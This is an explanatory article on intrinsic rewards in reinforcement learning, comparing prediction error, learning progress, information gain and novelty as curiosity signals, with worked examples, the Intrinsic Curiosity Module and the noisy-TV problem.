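# Prediction error, learning progress and information gain as intrinsic rewards

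## The setting and the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a task, such as the score in a game, and is then called extrinsic. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own learning or experience. Researchers add intrinsic rewards mainly to make agents explore.

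Three intrinsic rewards depend on a forward model, which the agent learns in order to predict what will happen after a given action. Prediction error rewards the agent according to how wrong the model was, learning progress according to how fast the model is improving, and information gain according to how much an observation changed the agent's beliefs. All three seem to reward curiosity, and they often favour similar behaviour where everything can be learned, but randomness makes them favour different behaviour.

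The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published two versions of the idea in 1991. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* used the model's error as the reward, and *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* used the model's improvement. Schmidhuber made the change because random events keep causing prediction errors however much the model learns. The first version had assumed that a model will improve wherever its error is high, which he later called optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, used information gain instead, rewarding the agent for changes in its estimated probabilities. Learning progress was taken up in developmental robotics, where Oudeyer,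 Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, used it to drive a robot on a baby's play mat. Oudeyer and Kaplan also published a typology of intrinsic motivations in 2007. The deep-learning revival dates from about 2015, when Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, turned a neural network's errors into a bonus for agents playing Atari video games. *VIME* (2016) extended information gain to neural networks.

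### The loop and the reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment responds with a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a, and with a reward r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

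where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Many algorithms, Q-learning among them, keep an estimate of the return that will follow each action in each state and correct it a little after every step. In this way a reward at the end of a long sequence gradually raises the estimates for the actions that led to it.

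An agent can learn from rewards only once it has found one. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and reaching the exit takes twenty correct choices between two branches. An agent that chooses at random, and starts again after a wrong turn, reaches the exit about once in a million attempts. Until then it has no evidence that any action is better than another. Rewards like this are called sparse, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) counts them among the main obstacles to deep reinforcement learning.

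An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The standard recipe adds it to the reward from the task:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task reward. It has no natural value, since the task reward may be in game points while the intrinsic reward is in bits or squared errors, so the designer has to tune it. Setting β to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and dropping r_extrinsic leaves an agent that only explores. Some designers shrink β over time, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this option in the formula. The learning algorithm does not need to change, because it maximises whatever reward it receives.

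Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call a motivation intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. A reward for the gap between a prediction and an outcome meets this definition, but a reward for a full battery does not, even if the robot measures the battery itself. The literature sometimes confuses "intrinsic" with "internal", though a motive can be both internal and extrinsic. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's example, a child does homework because it may lead to a dream job. The motive is internal because nobody else is applying pressure, but it is extrinsic because the child is working for a separate outcome. Hunger is also internal but extrinsic.

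### The forward model

The environment has true transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which the agent does not know. The forward model p̂(s′ | s, a) is the agent's estimate of them. In a small world, the model can be a table of counts. Storck and colleagues estimate each probability by dividing the number of times action a in state s led to s′ by the number of times the agent tried a in s. If pushing a door has opened it on three tries out of four, the model gives "open" a probability of 0.75.

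No such table can cover every possible screen of a video game, so a neural network replaces it. The network may output a full probability distribution or a single best guess. Stadie and colleagues' network makes a single guess about a compressed version of the next screen.

The forward model and the policy are therefore trained together. The model learns to predict, and the policy learns to maximise reward, part of which depends on the model's performance. These objectives can conflict, because a policy rewarded for the model's errors would keep receiving high reward if the model never learned.

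### Entropy, divergence and bits

If a forecast gives an event probability p, the event's surprisal is −log₂ p, measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprisal, and an event with probability 1/8 carries three. Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since most tosses come out as expected, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

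The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose a forecaster put the probability of rain on Saturday at 0.5 yesterday and puts it at 0.9 today. The divergence of today's forecast from yesterday's is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Swapping the two forecasts gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Information gain applies this measure to beliefs, with p as the belief after an observation and q as the belief before it. Some researchers, including Storck and colleagues, use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

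### Two kinds of uncertainty

More observation can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. It also has a display that, once running, shows a digit set by the button the agent presses and a colour drawn at random. The agent knows the probability of each colour exactly, so its uncertainty about the next colour is purely aleatoric. Its uncertainty about whether the alarm will ever ring is epistemic, and the agent can resolve it by choosing an inspection mode when the machine starts.

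Most forecasts mix uncertainty that learning can reduce with uncertainty that it can't, and a forecast's entropy does not show how much there is of each. Take a coin known to be fair and another whose bias could be anything. Before the first toss, the right forecast for either coin is one half, with an entropy of one bit. A thousand tosses would teach an agent nothing about the fair coin but would give it a close estimate of the other coin's bias. An agent that considers only how unpredictable the next toss is cannot tell these situations apart. This is the underlying cause of the noisy-TV problem, in which a source of unpredictable observations captures a curious agent's attention.

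Whether uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on the agent. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that runs fast into a wall and bounces off unpredictably. Classical mechanics determines the bounce, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. The robot will never have that knowledge, so the bounce is effectively random to it.

### Novelty

Novelty is how rarely the agent has visited a state. A common novelty bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. With β = 1, a state visited four times gets a bonus of 1/2, and a state visited a hundred times gets 1/10. A stricter version gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards. Unlike the three signals above, neither bonus uses a forward model.

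Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, note that count bonuses perform nearly optimally when there are few states and the agent can keep a table of them. Count bonuses and prediction errors also tend to fall together, since a model usually predicts familiar places better. Because of this link, researchers use the field's terms loosely. Stadie and colleagues, for example, relied on it when they substituted prediction error for counts they could not keep, and they call the result a "novelty function".

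The difference matters when there is more to learn in some places than in others. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds noise. All unopened boxes are equally novel, so a count bonus on individual boxes gives no reason to prefer red ones. An agent rewarded for its model's improvement can work out that it should open the next red box.

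A novelty bonus can even keep an agent from learning the one thing worth finding out. On the alarm machine, inspection answers the question about the alarm but permanently turns off the display. Viteri and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for observations it had rarely seen and proved that, over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection. This is because inspection replaces the display's varied observations with the same blank one at every step.

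### A reward that changes as the agent learns

Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. The exit of the maze, for example, gives a reward of 1 on both the first visit and the thousandth. An intrinsic reward changes with the agent's experience. A transition that gave a large bonus early on may later give almost none because the model has learned to predict it, even though the environment is the same.

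Designers want the bonus to fall to zero once there is nothing left to learn, so that the agent then pursues only the task. A bonus that persists can bias the final policy away from the best one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this persistence to rewards that mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

Standard algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of rewards. Intrinsic rewards can break this assumption because they also depend on the table of visit counts or the current weights of the model, which the agent usually doesn't see. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compare the agent to someone whose pay differs between odd and even time steps, a fixed rule that looks erratic without a clock. They add the counts, or a summary that does the same job, to the state the policy sees, and this improved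 exploration under several kinds of bonus. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that old bonuses also linger in the agent's estimates of future return, so the agent may keep going back for rewards that no longer exist.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Stadie and colleagues acknowledged the problem but did not find it a major issue in their Atari experiments. However, they retrained the forward model only once every 50,000 observations, so the bonus could shift little between updates. A model that learns at every step might cause more trouble.

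### Two switches

A world with two switches is enough to contrast the three signals. One switch works a lamp that always lights. The other works a device, called the coin here, that lights at random half the time. The agent is not told either fact. It assumes only that each switch has some fixed probability θ of producing light, and its goal is to learn θ.

At the start, the agent treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This uniform belief is written Beta(1,1). The Beta family is convenient because updating only requires counting. Each "on" adds one to the first number, and each "off" adds one to the second. With a belief of Beta(a,b), the agent predicts that the next press will produce light with probability a/(a+b).

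The agent has now pressed each switch eight times. The lamp lit on all eight presses, and the coin lit on four.

| | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Results so far | 8 on, 0 off | 4 on, 4 off |
| Belief about θ | Beta(9,1) | Beta(5,5) |
| Forecast of "on" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| True probability of "on" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the true outcome | 0 bits | 1 bit |
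| Standard deviation of the belief about θ | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Novelty bonus, 1/√N | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The agent has pressed both switches equally often, so novelty gives it no reason to prefer either. The coin is much harder to predict than the lamp, but the agent's forecast for the coin is already exactly right. Its forecast for the lamp is still 0.1 too low and will get closer to the true probability with every press. However, the agent cannot see the true probabilities, and according to its own beliefs, it knows the coin's θ less precisely than the lamp's. Which switch should a curious agent press next?

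## Prediction error as a reward

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep pressing the coin for as long as the experiment ran, although its forecast for the coin is already exactly right. The reward measures the difference between the forecast and each outcome, and that difference persists because the outcomes are random.

The oldest version of the reward is the distance between the next state that the forward model predicted, ŝ′, and the one that arrived:

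r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

Schmidhuber proposed this reward in February 1991, and *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) writes it in this form. His design had two recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. One was the forward model, and the other, the controller, chose the actions. The model learned to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller learned to choose actions that increased them. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) calls this a zero-sum game, because the model's loss is the controller's gain. Schmidhuber expected the same rule to produce both curiosity and boredom. Once the controller had provoked a surprise often enough, the model would learn to predict it, the reward would fall, and the controller would turn to something the model could not yet predict.

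Later researchers kept the rule and changed the measure of error. Many of them use squared error in a feature space. An encoder, written φ, is a network that turns a raw observation, such as a screen, into a shorter list of numbers called features. The forward model predicts the features of the next state, and the reward is

r = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction. Stadie and colleagues' bonus, computed on compressed Atari screens, belongs to this type.

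If the model outputs probabilities, the natural measure is surprisal:

r = −log p̂(s′ | s, a)

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games.

Squared error and surprisal are closely related. Suppose the model's forecast for a single number is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on ŝ′ with standard deviation σ. The surprisal in nats is then

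−ln p̂(s′) = (s′ − ŝ′)²/2σ² + ln σ + ½ ln 2π

If σ is fixed at 1, surprisal reduces to half the squared error plus a constant, as Aubret and colleagues show. Rewarding squared error therefore amounts to rewarding the surprisal of a model that is equally confident in every prediction. Achiam and Sastry's network also learned σ, which makes the reward grow more slowly with noise. For an outcome whose noise the model has learned perfectly, a noise standard deviation of 1 gives an average squared error of 1 and an average surprisal of 2.05 bits. With a standard deviation of 10, these rise to 100 and 5.37 bits. Noisier outcomes still produce more reward, but the increase is proportionally much smaller with surprisal. In Achiam and Sastry's tests, surprisal clearly outperformed the plain distance between prediction and outcome on the harder control tasks, and they suggest that the learned variances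 carried useful information about what was unfamiliar.

When outcomes are continuous, a confident and correct forecast can have negative surprisal, because a probability density can exceed 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average surprisal in the example above is −1.27 bits. An agent that receives a negative reward at every step does best to end the episode quickly, for instance by dying. In games where the agent could die, Achiam and Sastry prevented this by shifting all the bonuses so that their mean was never negative.

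### What the agent earns on average

A single prediction error doesn't show whether the model was wrong or the outcome was random. Averaging over many outcomes of the same action separates these two causes.

Let m be the true average of the next state after action a in state s. The gap s′ − ŝ′ is the sum of two smaller gaps, s′ − m and m − ŝ′. Squaring the sum gives the square of each gap and a cross term, 2(s′ − m)·(m − ŝ′). The cross term averages to zero, because s′ − m averages to zero and the other factor is constant. This leaves

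E‖s′ − ŝ′‖² = E‖s′ − m‖² + ‖m − ŝ′‖²

The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome. The second is the model's squared bias, which is the square of the difference between its prediction and the true average. Suppose a robot's push rolls a ball 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the model predicts 6. The expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Practice can reduce the 16 to zero but not the 9.

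Surprisal splits in a similar way. Its average under the true probabilities p is

−Σ p(s′) log p̂(s′) = −Σ p(s′) log p(s′) + Σ p(s′) log [p(s′) / p̂(s′)]

or, in the notation of entropy and divergence,

E[−log p̂(s′)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ p̂)

Only the divergence D(p ‖ p̂) depends on the model. The entropy H(p) is a property of the environment, so even a perfect model would have an average surprisal of H(p).

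Variance is the noise floor of expected squared error, and entropy is the noise floor of expected log loss. Learning can reduce only the remaining term, the squared bias or the divergence, so a reward meant to encourage learning should include only that term. Prediction-error rewards also include the noise floor, which some later methods estimate and subtract.

In practice, a predictor may not be able to remove even the reducible part of its error. Bhaskara and Wang note that a network trained on squared error approaches the true average if it is large enough and trains for long enough, but a real network may stop short of it. The remaining bias then behaves like noise. Schmidhuber made a similar point in 2010 about his first curiosity reward, which can keep drawing the controller to situations where the predictor lacks the computing power to improve.

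Achiam and Sastry defined surprise as the divergence D(p ‖ p̂). They could not compute it without knowing p, so they dropped the entropy term and used surprisal, knowing that it includes the noise. They defend this approximation for cases where the entropy is small and the model is still far from the truth. Aubret and colleagues derive squared error by a similar step and point out that dropping the term for the world's randomness amounts to assuming a deterministic world.

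The approximation fails badly once the model is accurate. Achiam and Sastry acknowledge that an agent with a perfect model would seek out the noisiest transitions it could find. They argue that this may not matter in practice, because the bonus provides most of its benefit long before the model is perfect. If the agent has found the task's reward by the time the bonus measures only the entropy of the transitions, it can pursue that reward instead.

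The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the agent finding the task's reward before the noise becomes the largest intrinsic reward within reach. In a mostly predictable world with one noisy area, the model may learn the predictable part quickly, leaving the noisy area with the highest prediction error early in training. Achiam and Sastry's experiments did little to test this, because their control tasks were deterministic and the randomness in their Atari games came from repeating each action for a random number of frames.

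### The lamp and the coin

The two switches are the most extreme cases of the decomposition. After eight presses of each, the agent forecasts light with probability 0.9 for the lamp and 0.5 for the coin. The table gives the average reward for the next press, calculated from the true probabilities. For squared error, "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, and the forecast probability is the prediction.

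| | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| – variance of the outcome | 0 | 0.25 |
| – squared bias of the model | 0.01 | 0 |
| Expected surprisal | 0.152 bits | 1 bit |
| – entropy of the outcome | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| – divergence of the model from the truth | 0.152 bits | 0 bits |

The coin earns about 6.6 times as much reward as the lamp under surprisal and 25 times as much under squared error, even though all of its reward comes from noise and all of the lamp's comes from something the agent could still learn.

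More experience cannot make the lamp's expected surprisal higher than the coin's. The coin's expected surprisal is one bit plus a non-negative divergence, so it never drops below one bit. After n presses of the lamp's switch, the forecast of light is (n+1)/(n+2), and the expected surprisal is log₂[(n+2)/(n+1)], which starts at one bit and falls with every press. An agent that chooses the switch with the higher expected surprisal will therefore never return to the lamp, and its forecast for the lamp will stay at 0.9.

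Pressing the coin again even makes the forecast slightly worse. If the ninth press produces light, the forecast moves to 6/11 and the expected surprisal rises to 1.006 bits. The agent's expected reward increases slightly because its model has become less accurate.

In practice, the agent has to judge each switch by the rewards it has collected, and these also favor the coin. Over the first eight presses, the lamp yielded 3.17 bits in total and the coin yielded 9.30.

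The outcome would be different if every switch controlled a lamp. Suppose the agent finds a second lamp whose switch it has never pressed. Its forecast for that lamp is one half, so the expected surprisal is one bit, compared with 0.152 bits for the familiar lamp. The agent would press the new switch and learn how it works, and the reward would then fall, as Schmidhuber intended. Prediction error works well as a reward when there is no noise, which explains much of its success in video games. One remedy for noise may therefore be to keep it out of what the model has to predict.

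### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The best-known attempt to do this is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They considered an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts pixels will keep making errors on the leaves, and an agent rewarded for those errors may keep watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

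Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver, and things that do neither, such as the leaves. Good features would represent the first two and ignore the leaves. To learn such features without designing them by hand, ICM uses three networks. At each time step it works as follows:

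1. The encoder turns the current state s and the next state s′ into features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. The inverse model receives both sets of features and guesses which action a the agent took between them.
3. The forward model receives φ(s) and the actual action a, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖² as its intrinsic reward, where η sets the scale.

A state here consists of four successive greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 values, which the encoder reduces to 288 features. The encoder and the inverse model learn together from errors in predicting the action, and the forward model learns from its own prediction errors. The combined training objective weights the inverse model's loss at 0.8 and the forward model's at 0.2.

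The inverse model is essential because an encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's error could give every screen the same features. The forward model would then always be right, and the reward would be zero everywhere. The inverse model's loss rules this solution out because the agent's action can't be inferred from features that are the same for every screen.

The inverse model should also keep the leaves out of the features. Their movement does not depend on which button the agent pressed, so it does not help the inverse model predict the button, and training does not favour encoding it in any of the 288 features. If the features omit the leaves, the forward model does not have to predict them, and they add nothing to its error. ICM still rewards the full sum of noise and bias, but it is meant to measure both in a feature space that excludes most of the noise.

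This works only for noise that reveals nothing about the agent's actions. It would fail for the coin, whose light comes on only if the agent has pressed the switch. Because the light is excellent evidence about the action, the features would include it, the forward model would still fail to predict it, and the agent would keep pressing the switch. Aubret and colleagues, drawing on experiments by Burda and colleagues, list sensitivity to randomness caused by the agent's own actions as a weakness of ICM.

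The features can also leave out too much. Aubret and colleagues note that they may not represent consequences that appear several steps after an action, because the inverse model compares only neighbouring states. The features may also leave out the vehicle with another driver, which Pathak and colleagues want them to include, because its movements will often give little information about what the agent has just done.

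### Tests in VizDoom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in 2017 on two video games. One was VizDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter *Doom*. Their map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent could move forward, left or right or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 only for finding a vest, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. The learning algorithm, A3C, ran twenty copies of the agent in parallel. Pathak and colleagues compared ICM with A3C alone, which explored by taking occasional random actions, and with a curious agent that predicted pixels instead of features. They ran each method three times.

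The experiments made the task harder by starting the agent farther from the vest. When the agent started at random in one of 17 places, some of them close to the vest, A3C without curiosity could learn the task, though the curious agents learned faster. From a fixed room 270 steps away by the best route, A3C without curiosity failed, while both curious agents succeeded at about the same speed. From a room 350 steps away, only ICM found the vest, and it reached a perfect score in 66% of runs.

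To test the effect of noise, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with static and started the agent 270 steps from the vest. ICM still reached a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the same task without static, struggled. This is good evidence that the features can filter out noise, but the static was as easy a case as possible for ICM because it filled a fixed region of the screen and was unrelated to the agent's actions.

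ICM also did better than VIME, the information-gain method, in the 270-step task: ICM with A3C scored 100%, while VIME averaged 46.1%. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because VIME ran on a different learning algorithm, TRPO, and its score came from another group's paper. In a separate test, agents that received random numbers in place of the curiosity reward never found the vest, so a fluctuating bonus alone was not enough.

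In separate tests, Pathak and colleagues removed the task's reward altogether. The VizDoom agent learned to follow corridors and often crossed the whole map. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although nothing rewarded it for surviving. This is probably because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same opening stretch, which its model soon learns to predict. Progress stopped at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Clearing the pit took a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, which the agent never managed, so it never received any reward from the far side.

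Pathak and colleagues then moved the agent from the first level to the next two. The table shows the average distance it covered, with curiosity as the only reward throughout.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1 policy after 1.5 million more training iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New policy, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New policy, longer training | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

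The unchanged policy did badly on Level 2, which takes place at night and looks very different, but further training more than made up for this. On Level 3, which looks like Level 1, the unchanged policy worked well at first, but further training damaged it. The agent reached a point it could not pass, and its model had already learned most of what came before, so the reward fell almost to zero. The policy slowly degenerated as it trained on almost no signal. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. Schmidhuber had wanted boredom to send the controller somewhere new, but the agent on Level 3 could not reach anywhere new.

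These results made prediction error popular again and show that it can guide exploration over hundreds of steps without help from the task. However, both games follow largely fixed rules, so most of the prediction error came from things the model could learn. Apart from the static, the tests give little information about what happens when the error comes from things the model cannot learn.

### Predicting where the model will fail

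ICM computes an error only after the agent has acted. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) added a network, the self-model, that predicts the world model's errors in advance. Schmidhuber's first system had used a similar idea. As he later described it, one output of the model learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller tried to find actions that would activate that output.

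Haber and colleagues built a simulated playroom, ten metres square, for an agent that could move, turn and push objects within two metres. The self-model receives the last two camera images and a possible action, and predicts how large the world model's error will be at each of the next T steps. The sum of these predictions is the action's score, σ(a). The agent chooses among actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(k·σ(a)), where the constant k sets how strongly the agent prefers high scores. It can therefore compare actions by their expected errors without trying each one first.

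In the most successful version, the world model was an inverse model, which inferred the agent's action from the images before and after it. Its error fell at first, as it learned how the agent's own movements change the view. The error then rose because the agent started seeking out objects, whose behaviour is harder to learn. Interactions with objects eventually took up about 60% of all frames. With two objects in the room, the agent also learned to bring them together and play with both when predictions reached 40 steps ahead, but not when they reached only five.

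The play improved the world model. Haber and colleagues compared the curious agent's model with an identical one whose agent acted at random and interacted with objects in only 0.4% of frames. On test scenes with objects, the curious agent's model was 51.1% accurate at identifying the force the agent had applied, compared with 42.1% for the random agent's model. Its features were also more useful for telling 16 shapes apart, with 28.5% accuracy compared with 12.3%.

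A self-model changes how the agent finds errors, but the agent still seeks the same total of noise and bias. A perfect self-model would predict one bit of surprisal from the coin on every press. Inverse models also have unlearnable cases. In an example from Haber and colleagues, an agent presses an object straight into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the force cannot be inferred from the images and the error stays high. Haber and colleagues also tried a world model that predicted ICM-style features, but were unsure whether it fully solved the problem. For future work, they proposed including learning progress in the agent's motivation as one remedy.

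## The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is named after a situation in which an agent faces a television and has a button that switches it to a random channel. The forward model cannot predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward by pressing the button and never needs to go anywhere else. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine, and *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) refers to "couch-potato" issues.

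The noise floor explains why the reward never runs out, but the trap also depends on how the agent responds to it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, state the argument briefly, and Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, give a formal version. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With enough experience, the forward model converges to the true transition probabilities.
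2. The expected surprisal of a transition then equals the transition's entropy.
3. The agent chooses whichever actions bring it the most reward.
4. The agent therefore settles where the entropy is highest.

Real models rarely converge everywhere, partly because the agent decides where to collect data. But noise can trap an agent before its model converges. The agent with the lamp and the coin gave up on the lamp while its forecast there was still 0.1 too low. The noise only has to give more reward than anything else within reach. A television with 30 equally likely channels gives an agent rewarded for surprisal at least log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, per press on average. An untried lamp gives one bit on the first press and less on every press after that. In a large world, a slow-learning model may delay the trap, because many other places will still produce large errors.

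Where the agent settles also depends on how the designer measures error. Surprisal leads it to the source with the highest entropy, and squared error leads it to the one with the highest variance, which can be a different source. For example, a dial might show 10 on 5% of presses and 0 on the rest. Its entropy is only 0.29 bits, compared with one bit for the coin, but its variance is 4.75, compared with 0.25. The agent would therefore prefer the coin if rewarded for surprisal and the dial if rewarded for squared error.

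A test with idealised agents almost exactly meets the premises. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes agents that assign a weight to every environment they might be in, predict by averaging over these environments, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Two of these agents earn reward for observations they considered improbable, which amounts to seeking knowledge only if every candidate environment is deterministic. *AIXIjs* (2017) put both agents in a grid with a noisy tile next to the starting square. Both stopped exploring and watched the tile, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally.

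### Distance, discounting and resets

The noisy tile was as easy to reach as possible. An agent maximises its discounted return, so noise farther away is worth less to it. Suppose noise k steps away pays h bits per step, the journey pays nothing, and the agent's present surroundings pay c bits per step indefinitely. The discounted return is γᵏh/(1 − γ) for going and c/(1 − γ) for staying, so the agent should go if

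γᵏh > c

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, noise a hundred steps away is worth almost nothing to the agent, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth 37% as much as the same noise close by. Aslanides and colleagues use the term effective horizon for the number of steps an agent must plan ahead to ignore only a small share of its possible return. If that share is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 steps for γ = 0.99.

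Heavy discounting usually only delays the trap. If the agent's surroundings are learnable, c falls towards zero as the model improves, and even a heavily discounted television will eventually be worth more. If the surroundings contain some noise, c stays above zero and the agent may stay where it is. In practice, errors in the agent's value estimates may also keep it from detecting a very small difference. But a horizon short enough to make the agent ignore distant noise also makes it ignore distant things worth learning, and it doesn't protect against noise the agent can trigger immediately (k = 0).

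Resets help if episodes are short. If the noise is k steps from the start, an agent can spend at most T − k steps of a T-step episode watching it, and none if k ≥ T. But in a 500-step episode, an agent that starts 100 steps from a noisy television can spend up to 80% of its time watching it. Each reset also returns the agent to the opening area, which is already familiar and so offers little intrinsic reward to draw it away from the noise.

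An agent cannot be distracted by a noisy TV that lies beyond an obstacle it cannot pass. Pathak and colleagues' agent could not get past a pit in *Super Mario Bros.*, so it would not have reached a television on the other side.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

The name "noisy TV" covers several situations that need different remedies. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish noise that is independent of everything else, noise that depends on the state, and noise that depends on the action. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates noise already present in the environment from noise the agent triggers. An outcome that follows a rule can cause the same problem if the model cannot learn the rule.

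**Noise in the observation**, such as static from a faulty camera, affects what the agent sees but not what happens in the environment. If the static is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same amount to the average reward for every action, so in principle it does not change which action is best. It can still hide the smaller differences in reward that the agent needs to learn from. Static that appears only when the agent faces a particular wall is worse, because the agent can raise its reward by facing that wall.

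**Randomness in the transition** affects the state of the environment. A guard may wander at random, or a controller may sometimes repeat the previous action. The possible outcomes are often few and familiar, but the agent can't tell which will come next.

**Noise on demand** appears when the agent takes a particular action, such as pressing the channel button. It is the most dangerous kind because the agent may be able to produce it anywhere and at every step.

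**Lawful but unpredictable outcomes** seem random only because the agent's model doesn't capture the rule behind them. Suppose a traffic light changes exactly once a minute and the agent looks at it once a second. If its model receives only the current colour, the best forecast is a 1-in-60 chance of a change, and the agent earns an average of 0.12 bits per second indefinitely. A model that also received the previous minute's observations would predict every change, and the reward would fall to zero. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm or too limited a model can have the same effect as missing information. A better model can help in these cases, but it can't make a real coin toss more predictable.

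Jarrett and colleagues compared the first three kinds of noise in a small maze. The agent had no task reward, saw only the 5-by-5 area around it, and had to get past four blocks. They tested BYOL-Explore, a method that rewards errors in predicting learned features, three times in each setting. Without noise, the agent got past all four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, it rarely got beyond the second, and it did about as badly when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of all frames. When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, it kept choosing that action indefinitely.

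### The large-scale study of 2018

Burda and colleagues tested what curiosity could achieve without a task reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. Each agent's reward was the squared error of a forward model in a feature space. Except in a few tests that added a task reward, they also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, losing a life returned the agent to the familiar start of the game.

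They compared four ways of representing a screen:

- Pixels, with no encoder.
- Random features, from a network whose random initial weights never change.
- Features from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress each screen and reconstruct it.
- Inverse-dynamics features, which ICM uses.

Burda and colleagues looked for features that were stable during training, compact enough to predict, and sufficient, meaning they kept the important information. No option clearly offered all three.

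| | Pixels | Random | VAE | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

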